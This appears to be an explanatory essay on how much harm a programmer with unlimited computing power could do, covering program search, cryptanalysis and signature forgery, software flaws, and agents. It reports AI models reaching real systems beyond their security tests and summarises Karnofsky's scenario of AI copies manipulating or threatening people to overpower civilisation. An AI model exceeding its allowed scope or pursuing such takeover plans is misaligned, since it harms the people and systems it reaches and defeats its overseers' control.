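# How much harm a programmer with unlimited computing power could do, and whether safety costs usefulness

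## What does it mean to give one programmer unlimited computation?

Unlimited computation is a common assumption in theoretical computer science and AI safety research. Theorists assume that a program can take as many steps as it needs, then work out what it would do. In one thought experiment, a single skilled programmer has this power. How much harm could the programmer do, on purpose or by accident? And does an algorithm powerful enough to be very useful also have to be dangerous?

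Yitz (2020), in *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, presented the thought experiment as a short story on the forum LessWrong. A black laptop appears on a porch with a message from God. Its screen has two input fields. The upper one takes code in any language that an ordinary computer could run. The lower one takes a natural number of any finite length, which sets how many computations the laptop performs each second. Exactly one minute later, the output, if there is any, appears at the bottom of the screen. The laptop computes in a "bubble universe" with its own physics, so the speed of light does not limit it. Yitz turned the story into a public question after failing to think of many interesting uses for the laptop. Readers' suggestions included breaking encrypted data, searching for proofs of famous theorems, and building superhuman AI within a day.

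### Physical, finite and infinite machines

Unlike the laptop, even the largest ordinary computer is limited by physics. *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) puts the combined speed of all the world's computers, phones and servers at roughly 10^20 to 10^22 operations a second. The physical limit is far higher, but the whole universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. *Universal Limits on Computation*, by Krauss and Starkman, gives nearly the same figure for the future. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, an observer can only ever collect a finite amount of energy, enough to process about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. There are 2^400 different 50-byte files, or about 2.6 × 10^120, so a computer made out of the entire universe could not try them all by brute force.

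In the story, Yitz's laptop can perform any finite number of operations. *Unphysically large finite computer* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates how large a finite number can be. With some cleverness, people might get 10^100 operations out of this universe. Performing 10^(10^100) operations would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. The hardware for 9↑↑4 operations, a tower of four nines in which each is the exponent of the one below, would not fit in the observable universe.

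Nobody could type 9↑↑4 in decimal, however, because it has far too many digits. The natural solution is a lower field that accepts a short program which prints the number. A reader of the story pointed out that some programs never print anything because they never stop, and the field would have to recognise and refuse them. No ordinary computer can do that in general, however fast it is.

The task of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop is the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program solves it. Suppose that a program H did. Then somebody could write a second program, Q, which takes the code of any program P and calls H to find out whether P halts when it receives its own code as input. If H returns "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H returns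 "no", Q stops. Now run Q on its own code. Q halts if and only if Q does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. (Textbooks credit Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not even occur in it, and that Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952 and Martin Davis the name in 1958, though they think some credit to Turing is fair.)

That proof holds however fast the computer is. Speed only helps confirm that a program does halt. *Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of the subject, describes a program that runs another program and outputs 1 if that program halts. If the other program never halts, the first one runs forever without giving an answer.

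For programs of a given size, there is a number of steps after which any program still running will run for ever. Size is usually measured with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Write S(n) for the largest number of steps that any machine with n internal states and two symbols takes before halting, starting from a blank tape. Any such machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870 by settling the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines. S(6) is larger than a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. No program computes S(n) for every n, because that program would solve the halting problem. So a programmer who sees an empty output field after a minute cannot in general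 tell whether the code needed a higher speed or would have run for ever.

Unlimited finite computation means that the programmer can run any halting program to completion at once, however many steps it takes. It does not include a way to detect that a program will never halt. If a laptop automatically chose a speed high enough to finish every halting program within a minute, an empty output field after that minute would prove that the program never halts. Such a laptop would be a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that can also solve problems no ordinary computer can.

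People move from discussing the finite machine to discussing a hypercomputer without noticing. Another reader of the story proposed code that calls the laptop from inside the laptop, each time at double the speed. The calls would take a minute, then half a minute, then a quarter, and infinitely many of them would finish in two minutes. Yitz answered that the laptop runs ordinary programs and gives them no way to reach the laptop itself. In *A computer to think about*, Edsger Dijkstra described a similar machine that takes one second for the first round of a loop and doubles its speed at every round. Dijkstra wrote that a mathematician will want to know what state the machine is in just after two seconds. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (Broersma, Stepney and Wendin, 2017) examines this and other designs for hypercomputers and finds that they all require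 something physically unavailable, such as infinite precision or endlessly growing energy. Ord was more open to the possibility and thought that the failure to invent such a machine is only weak evidence that none can exist.

The vast finite computer and the hypercomputer differ little for most theoretical purposes, and Yudkowsky treats them as nearly interchangeable. But the finite machine, which is the one in the story, avoids the mathematical pitfalls of infinite quantities.

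### Searches, oracles and agents

Most of what a programmer could do with the laptop is some form of search. The program goes through every candidate in a finite list and keeps one that passes a test, or the one with the best score. The candidates might be keys, proofs, designs or whole programs. The specification is the exact statement of what the search should find. It can be a set of tests, a formula or a score.

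Even with unlimited computing power, a program can be hard to write, because the programmer has to know what it should calculate. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky imagines a student with a theory of chess in which the best program picks the move with the highest "ideal goodness". The theory has a symbol for this goodness and looks very formal. The student writes the code that draws the board and reads the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers in place of the goodness. But the student can't write the code that calculates it, because the symbol stands for something the student doesn't understand, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that.

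Prediction has a brute-force solution too, at least in theory. Solomonoff induction predicts by weighing every program that fits the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. For example, the sequence 010101 could come from a program that prints "01" over and over, or from one that prints those six digits followed by a thousand zeros. The repeating program is shorter, so it counts for more in predicting the seventh digit. As new digits come in, the method discards programs that got them wrong. No ordinary computer can run the full method, because it would have to deal with programs that never halt. The laptop could run a version that caps the programs' length and running time, and the programmer could set both caps as high as they liked.

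An oracle is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. (In computability theory, the word means an imaginary black box that may return answers no program could compute.) An agent also acts. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, sketches how. The agent builds a model of the world from what it observes, predicts the results of each available plan, ranks those futures by how good they are, and carries out a plan that leads to a highly ranked one. In practice the difference between an oracle and an agent can be small, because a person who does whatever an oracle recommends is acting for it.

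As working definitions, safety means a low chance of severe harm from running an algorithm or using its output, and usefulness means how much the algorithm helps with the tasks people want done.

Harm could reach the world from the laptop by three routes:

1. Deliberate misuse. The programmer wants something harmful, and the laptop finds it.
2. A badly stated goal. The programmer wants something harmless, and the search returns a result that meets the specification and does damage all the same.
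3. Events inside the computation. The run itself does the harm, whatever comes out at the end. If one of the programs in a huge search amounted to a mind in pain, for instance, that would be bad even if nobody ever looked at the output.

MIRI's essay describes a small, real case in which the stated goal differed from what the researchers might have meant. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. One of the winning designs left out the capacitors a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit oscillated, as the specification required, but it might not have done so in a room without a computer. Nobody was hurt, and the search was weak compared with what the laptop could run.

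### Why theorists assume unlimited computation

Nobody has a laptop with unlimited computing power or expects to get one, but people still study what a program would do if computing power were no constraint. Yudkowsky calls this unbounded analysis, and the standard example is chess.

A machine could play chess perfectly if it could search every possible game to the end. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains how. The machine lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on until every game ends, as the rules guarantee it will. It then works backwards from the final positions, counting a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had wrongly argued that no machine could play chess. He thought machines were suited to arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from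 the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from another. This was part of his argument that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, concealed a human player, which it did.

It is also hopeless in practice. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves by each side, which makes around 10^120 lines of play, as many as Lloyd and Reilly's limit on operations for the whole universe. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take over 10^90 years, though the correct figure is over 10^106. The rest of Shannon's paper is about playing tolerably well instead, by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules of thumb, such as nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

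Yudkowsky concludes from this history that someone who knows how to solve a problem with unlimited computation may still be decades away from solving it with a real computer. But someone who cannot say how to solve it even with unlimited computation is confused about what the problem is, as Poe was, and more hardware will not fix that confusion. An exact definition of an ideal program also helps in arguments, because when critics show that the program would do something terrible, its author cannot claim to have meant something else.

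John Wentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020) identifies the hard parts of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, as the problems that would stay hard even with plentiful data, computing power and prediction. Wentworth compares alignment research to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver thinks about roads and hardly at all about petrol stations, because petrol stations are everywhere. In an electric car, the charging points would shape the whole route. Wentworth argues that computing power and data are growing so quickly that researchers should think of them as petrol. With enough of both, we know in principle how to get the best possible predictions, by something close to Solomonoff induction, so researchers can think of prediction the same way.

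MIRI's essay describes a simple goal that stayed hard to program even with vast computing power. A computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, has to make as much diamond as possible. In 2015 MIRI's researchers did not know how to write that program. Brute-force induction would find programs that predict the computer's sensor readings extremely well, but each is a black box in which nothing is labelled "carbon atom". If the goal were a score that arrives through a sensor, the computer could try every plan and pick the one with the highest predicted score. That method does not work for diamond, because the amount of diamond in the world is not a sensor reading, and more computation would not change that.

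In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell doubted the method because theorists expect some failures only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and no existing algorithm shows them. His example was the suspicion that Solomonoff induction might go wrong because some of the programs it weighs could be hostile. Nobody plans to use Solomonoff induction, so Maxwell thought the amount of worry should depend on whether any algorithm would fail this way at sufficient scale or only this one.

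Wentworth agreed that a failure in one ideal algorithm does not show that a problem is hard, and gave a more careful version of the argument. Removing the limit on computation cannot make a problem harder, because every solution that worked under the limit still works without it. The designer does not have to use Solomonoff induction, so a problem that disappears without it was easy. Only a problem that nobody can solve by any method, even with unlimited computation, is a candidate for a hard one.

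This seems logically right, and it answers Maxwell on research priorities, but it is less reassuring about the laptop. Wentworth's designer knows to avoid the dangerous algorithm and is free to do so, whereas a programmer alone with Yitz's machine will probably start with whatever is shortest to write. With unlimited computation, that is brute force, such as a loop over all programs or a crude approximation of Solomonoff induction. A quirk of the idealised algorithm is then a real danger to everyone near the programmer.

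Yudkowsky concedes that unbounded analysis has another weakness. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes survive that an afternoon of testing would have exposed. Unbounded analysis can also accidentally exclude the problem it is meant to study. For example, an analysis of how an agent could safely design its own successor might let the agent simulate the successor exactly and check everything it will ever do. This requires the agent to be bigger than its successor, so the analysis leaves out the interesting case, in which the successor is at least as capable as the agent.

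Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, gave a different reason for assuming infinite computation. Hobson wrote that how hard each part of a problem is matters less than whether it can be solved before the rest. Good practical algorithms tend to approach some simple ideal as computing power grows, and the ideal is often easier to find. For example, trying every setting of a neural network is a simpler idea than backpropagation, which trains real networks by tracing errors back through them. Researchers can therefore find the ideal first, then look for approximations that real computers can run. *The Sweet Lesson*, a more recent essay, applies a similar idea to safety methods that AI developers are already trying, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Theorists would work out whether each method becomes safe as computation grows without limit, and experimenters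 would check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

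## What could the programmer compute, and what would stay out of reach?

The programmer's most general tool would be program search, which runs through all programs up to some length and returns the best one that meets a specification. The longest reply to *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power* recommends it as a kind of perfect compiler, which writes a program from a description of what the program should do.

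### Program search

Suppose the programmer wants a program that sorts lists. The search has four steps:

1. The programmer writes tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output.
2. The laptop lists every program up to 100 megabytes long. There are about 10^240,000,000 of them, a number with some 240 million digits.
3. The laptop runs each program on every test. It cuts off any program that exceeds a set number of steps, because some would never halt.
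4. Out of the programs that pass, the laptop returns the shortest and fastest.

If length did not matter, the search could return a table that lists the right answer for each test input. The table would pass every test but could not sort anything else. With enough tests, though, a real sorting routine is shorter than the table.

The number of tests needed depends on the length of the winning program. Suppose the programmer draws the tests at random from the cases the program will have to handle, and wants to rule out every program that gets more than 1% of those cases wrong. If the winner can be up to 100 megabytes long, that takes about 55 billion tests, because there are so many programs of up to that size that with fewer tests some bad ones would pass by luck. About 550,000 tests are enough if the winner is only a kilobyte long, since there are far fewer programs of that size.

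For sorting, the programmer can avoid this work by writing a short checker that confirms the output is in order and nothing is missing. Nobody can write a checker like that for spotting tumours in scans. The right answers have to come from real scans that doctors have labelled, which the laptop cannot supply.

Speed matters because the shortest program for a hard task often uses brute force. The shortest perfect chess program is probably something like Shannon's search of every game to the end, which is useless on any machine except the laptop. To measure speed, the programmer has to run each candidate program in an emulator of an ordinary computer and count the steps. A clock wouldn't work because the laptop runs at whatever speed the programmer typed in.

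The shortest program that passes the tests is usually not the fastest, so the programmer also has to decide how to balance length against speed. A simple rule is to set a maximum number of steps and take the shortest program that stays within it. Unless that program passed by tampering with the tests, anyone can then run it on a normal computer.

### Proofs and games

Proof search works in much the same way. In a formal language such as Lean, every line of a proof must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a simple program can check any proof. The laptop lists every text up to some length and keeps any that prove or disprove a given statement.

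One reader of Yitz's story suggested trying all texts shorter than 100 terabytes. That limit would leave plenty of room even for very long proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) puts the AI-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, at 17.4 million lines of Lean. At 50 characters a line, that is less than a gigabyte.

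The programmer still has to state the theorem correctly, because a checker can verify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended (Gasarch 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). If the search finds no proof, the programmer learns only that none fits within the limit.

Games are simpler because their rules specify the problem completely. With Shannon's method, the laptop could play perfect chess or Go at one move a minute, though that is far too slow for a fast video game such as StarCraft. Playing Go perfectly without the laptop would be harder, because a table of the best reply to each of its roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions would not fit in the observable universe.

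The programmer would therefore go back to program search and look for a compact player that runs on an ordinary computer. One method, suggested in the longest reply, is to make all the candidates play each other until one clearly wins, which requires no records of human games. The same method works for anything the programmer can simulate accurately.

### Which secrets would survive?

Cryptography shows where the laptop's power ends. Most ciphers have computational secrecy, which means they are safe only because attackers lack the computing power to break them. A few have information-theoretic secrecy, which means the encrypted message does not contain enough information to identify the original, so unlimited computation does not help.

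A strong modern cipher has a 256-bit key, which gives 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible keys. The laptop would try them all within its usual minute, but physics makes this hopeless for an ordinary computer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A computer that used only this much energy per key, just to count through the keys without testing them, would need about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would take more than 10^22 years to give off that much energy, and it will last for only about 10^10. A computer that erased nothing could in theory avoid Landauer's limit, but it would still have about 10^77 keys to get through.

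The attacker would then have 10^77 decrypted versions of the message and would have to recognise the right one. In 1949 Shannon worked out how long a message must be for the attacker to do this. A letter chosen at random from an alphabet of 26 carries about 4.7 bits of information. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5 bits, which leaves roughly 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter.

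A wrong key turns the message into random letters, and N random letters have about a 2^(−3.2N) chance of being readable English. With 2^256 keys to try, the attacker should expect about 2^(256 − 3.2N) readings that make sense but are wrong. For a message of 40 letters, that is 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. The laptop would produce all of them, and nothing in the encrypted text would show which one the sender wrote. The expected number of false readings falls to about one at 80 letters, a length Shannon called the unicity distance. At 100 letters, the chance of any false reading is about 1 in 2 × 10^19.

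Most real messages are much longer than 80 letters. Computers also tend to store text at eight bits a letter, which adds redundancy and shortens the distance to about 40 letters. So the laptop could read nearly all ordinary encrypted traffic. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately over the internet, would be even easier to break. Each user publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. In the usual schemes the public key determines the secret key, so the laptop could find the secret key without intercepting any messages.

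The programmer could not break a one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Each letter of the key shifts one letter of the message along the alphabet. For any five encrypted letters, one key gives MARCH, another gives APRIL, and there is one for every other five-letter string. All the keys are equally likely, so a programmer who tries them all gets a list of every five-letter string and no reason to prefer any of them.

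In Shannon's terms, each letter of the message comes with 4.7 bits of new key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the attacker never has enough redundancy to work out the key. If the sender uses one pad for two messages, the attacker has 6.4 bits of redundancy for every 4.7 bits of key, and the laptop can usually recover both messages. Shannon also proved that secrecy this strong requires a key at least as long as the message. People rarely use such pads because they would first have to exchange that much key by some safe route.

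### What computation cannot settle

Some mathematical questions, such as the halting problem, would also stay out of reach. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, points out that no finite procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The laptop could still solve particular equations by trying every whole number up to a given size. It could have found the solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 that mathematicians found in 2019, which uses numbers 17 digits long. But when an equation has no solution, the search fails at every size, and in general the programmer cannot tell whether to try larger numbers.

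Wolfram notes that every finite question has a finite procedure that answers it, even if nobody can run that procedure in practice. The laptop could run it. Many systems are what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to go through every step. That is a serious obstacle for physicists but not for the programmer, who could run a trillion trillion steps and look at the result. The laptop might never answer whether three bodies orbiting one another will stay stable forever, because that is not a finite question.

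Proof search would also fail on statements that are independent of the axioms. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it, so the search would find nothing, however long the proofs it checked. The programmer could add the hypothesis or its negation as a new axiom, but no computation would show which to choose. Gödel's theorem of 1931 implies that no finite number of added axioms can settle every question.

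Wolfram guessed that a substantial fraction of the famous unsolved problems are impossible to solve for reasons like these. That looks less likely after 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a single release in October in which OpenAI solved 372 major open problems, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so Wolfram could still be right about many of the others.

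The last limit is missing information about the world. As the longest reply in Yitz's thread says, the laptop would not immediately lead to cold fusion, because somebody would first have to write and debug an accurate physics simulator. Where scientists already know the equations, the laptop would help enormously. For a crystal with 28 electrons, describing their joint quantum state on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which the programmer would not need. But to predict how a particular piece of silicon behaves, the programmer would need to know its impurities, which someone has to measure.

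### Answers that are easy to check

In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagined a helper with a different limit. The genie answers a question only by pointing, in at most 1,000 characters of plain English, to evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it. If it has no answer, no such evidence exists. Aaronson's sample questions included where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are, where to point a radio telescope to find aliens, and how, in outline, to settle a famous mathematical problem.

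The laptop could do the mathematics if the solution has a formal proof. It could also print every possible 1,000-character answer about Flight 370, including the true one, but somebody would have to search the seabed to find out which one was true.

Readers of Aaronson's post also found limits to the genie. One asked for the winning numbers of future lotteries, and another replied that no convincing evidence of a random draw's result exists beforehand. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that people are bad at checking answers. If someone asks for a plan to stop climate change that people will expect to work, the genie might supply one that only sounds good.

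The genie takes its name from a class of problems in complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group requires looking at 44,850 pairs. Finding one by brute force among three billion users could require trying over 10^2,200 groups, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

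The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP has a fast solution. Tens of thousands of these problems, including the one about Facebook, are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

A fast enough method would give people with ordinary computers much of what the laptop offers. They could find any proof of reasonable length, most cryptographic keys, and the shortest program that passes a set of tests within a time limit. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, recalls an old joke that a proof of P = NP would earn all seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes, because its discoverer could use it to solve the other six problems. But the one-time pad would still be unbreakable, and perfect chess would probably stay out of reach, since nobody knows a quick way to check that a move wins against every possible reply.

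The question was still open in early December 2026, despite two large results in the same field that autumn. In October OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which said that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor, where the hypothesis required a fixed multiple of n. The number of steps still grows much faster than any power of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the result gives no faster algorithm for some other NP problems. The best algorithm for finding a travelling salesman's shortest route still takes about 2^n steps for n cities.

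The second result came in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), the result does not carry over to P and NP, because a method that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than an ordinary computer.

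Experts disagree about how soon the P versus NP question will be settled. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post about that week's results, Aaronson (2026) reported feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow tells anyone who expects AI to settle the question soon "don't hold your breath".

A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that no ordinary computer can match the laptop on every NP problem, but today's encryption could still be unsafe, because the particular problems it relies on could turn out to be easy. Aaronson expects new algorithms to break some current cryptosystems. He is virtually certain that AI labs already have unpublished results of this kind, though much less sure what they are.

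### Do hard problems rule out powerful AI?

Some people argue that if P ≠ NP, AI can never become very powerful, because it will run into the same hard problems as everyone else. As Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the argument, most tasks that matter are in difficult complexity classes, so they can be solved only at small sizes. Even the best AI, the argument goes, will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than people can, and the slightly larger rewards will make little difference in the long run.

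Gwern thinks every one of these steps is questionable or false. The first relies on the usual case being as hard as the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet people have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also often change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow white lines painted on the floor.

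Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Based on their ratings, Komodo would score about 94% in a single game and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is hard in the complexity theorist's sense for both players, but the stronger one would still win almost every match.

Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argued that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to take over the world. They would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave people.

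Gwern's argument seems strong as a rebuttal. It shows that complexity theory gives little reason to think AI won't become powerful, though it doesn't prove that AI will. The mathematics of 2026 supports the argument, since AI systems found hundreds of proofs without any fast general method for NP problems. Fortnow now asks what P = NP would add, apart from breaking codes.

Codes are the exception because cryptographers choose problems that they believe are hard in nearly every case, and because an approximate answer is useless. Unlike a route 1% longer than the best one, a key with 1% of its bits wrong won't decrypt the message. Breaking codes is therefore where the laptop would have its clearest advantage over any real AI. Even so, Gwern notes that the mathematics is often among the least important parts of a system's security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show the US National Security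 Agency intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware, tapping fibre-optic cables and stealing keys.

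## How much deliberate harm could the programmer do, and what would limit it?

A programmer who wanted to do harm could begin by forging digital signatures. A signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Phones use signatures to check that an update came from the manufacturer, and browsers use them to check that a website belongs to the bank. The laptop can work out the secret key from the public one, so the programmer could sign anything in anyone's name.

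A new signature scheme would not help, because if anyone can check a signature, the laptop can try every possible signature until one passes. Two people who share a supply of secret random numbers can still prove to each other who they are, however much computing power a forger has. But, as with a one-time pad, they first have to exchange the numbers safely, which strangers on the internet can't easily do.

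A forged message still has to reach someone and have an effect. To read private traffic, the programmer needs a copy of it, which is easy to get from a café's Wi-Fi and much harder from a cable between two ministries. A forged update does nothing until it is on a device. Banks can reverse a fraudulent payment, and a clerk may ring the customer before sending a large one. Cryptocurrency is more exposed, because a valid signature is enough to spend it and nobody can reverse the payment. Even so, a thief who took a large share of the coins would probably make their price collapse.

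The wider damage would come from lost trust. If a few public forgeries convinced people that somebody could fake any digital signature, online banking and automatic updates might have to stop until engineers built a replacement for these signatures. The programmer could do this alone and without special equipment.

### Flaws in software

The programmer could also look for flaws that let an outsider take over a computer. Software suits the laptop well because a copy of a program behaves exactly like the original. The laptop could run the copy on every input up to some length and list the inputs that give an outsider control. The programmer could specify what counts as control fairly easily, since an operating system already has rules about who may do what.

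Anyone can download common operating systems and browsers, but a company's private code and settings are harder to obtain, so the programmer might first have to get into the company's network some other way. This often doesn't require an undiscovered flaw. During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

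Developers also fix flaws, and AI has made them faster at it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn. The programmer would still have the advantage, because the laptop could find every flaw that an input of a given length can trigger, and repeat the search for each new version. Developers would have to find and fix all of those flaws, then wait for users to install the fixes.

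In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). This suggests that attackers had been short of labour more than of flaws to exploit. The laptop could supply any amount of labour if the programmer had an agent to run on it.

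### An agent to do the work

A programmer who can write a strong agent and choose its goal can do at least as much as the agent can. We can therefore put a lower bound on what the programmer could do by estimating what the agent could do, without guessing the particular plan.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI could run on the computing power used to train it. He does not assume that the AI is any cleverer than a person. If it takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run, the computing power that trained it could then run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each, which is over a thousand times the number of people who work for Google and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

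These copies would have no bodies, but they could earn money by trading or doing research, rent more servers, and get people to help by paying, tricking or threatening them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population, so they should worry about the copies too.

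With unlimited computation, a budget no longer limits the number of copies, so the programmer could run trillions as easily as one. But Karnofsky's copies work over the internet, whereas a program on Yitz's laptop can send something out only when the minute is up. The laptop would be more like an enormous research institute that issues one report a minute than like a workforce. To get agents that act on their own, the programmer would have to move them to ordinary computers, where the number of copies again depends on how much hardware the programmer can rent or steal.

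The programmer also needs an agent. One candidate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. As with Solomonoff induction, the laptop could run only a capped version, but the code would be short. The programmer could also download a model. Martin reports that the NCSC's attackers were already using cheap, capable open models. In 2026, then, the programmer could do at least as much harm as an unlimited number of today's open models working together.

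A model needs data to learn from, and the laptop does not supply it. Hobson (2022), in *A Data limited future*, imagined a world in which a lack of data becomes the main limit on AI. Systems there can learn any task that people do often and that somebody can record. With enough robots and eggs to practise on, a system could learn to make omelettes. But it could not learn to make breakthroughs in AI, because there are too few examples to learn from.

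In the comments, however, Hobson blamed this limit on current neural networks rather than the data. AIXI trained on all of Wikipedia, he wrote, "would be vastly superhuman and terrifying". He gave no proof, and there may not be one, but the claim is plausible. Wikipedia describes much of physics, chemistry and human behaviour, and a program that predicted its text very well would have to capture much of that. People learn from far less text than language models do, so current methods fail to use some of what the data contains.

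Hobson's forecast for neural networks has held up less well, because AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics in 2026. Mathematics is a favourable case, since a proof checker can replace examples, and Hobson had allowed for progress there. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks at real AI more broadly and concludes that data shortages would slow its acceleration but not stop it. A lack of data therefore seems to be only a weak limit on the general capability of the programmer's agent, but it is a much stronger limit on what the agent could know about a particular building, company or person.

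The agent might also pursue a goal the programmer didn't intend, which would ruin the programmer's plan without making anyone else safer. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people worry too much about who controls a very capable AI and too little about how much power it confers. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage for a doomsday cult.

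### What one person could buy in 2026

Nobody has unlimited computation, but by 2026 one skilled person could buy enough to do work that would take a small team a year. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner estimated that the move would have taken a small team a full year, but with Anthropic's Claude it took 11 days.

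Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the copies of Claude were interfering with one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. 64 copies then worked in parallel. Separate copies, told to assume the code was wrong, reviewed every change.

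The translation took about two days, and none of the resulting code worked. Claude then spent around 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compilation errors, and most of the remaining time went on getting the tests to pass, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices, which Sumner, who works for Anthropic, did not have to pay.

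The computation replaced a huge amount of writing and proofreading, but Sumner already had an almost perfect specification in the old program and its test suite, which made a million separate checks. Somebody trying to invent a weapon has no working original to compare it with.

Attacks on computer networks more closely match the malicious programmer's aims. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for the AI to find, but Zero Energy had none. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The results below are from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

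| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

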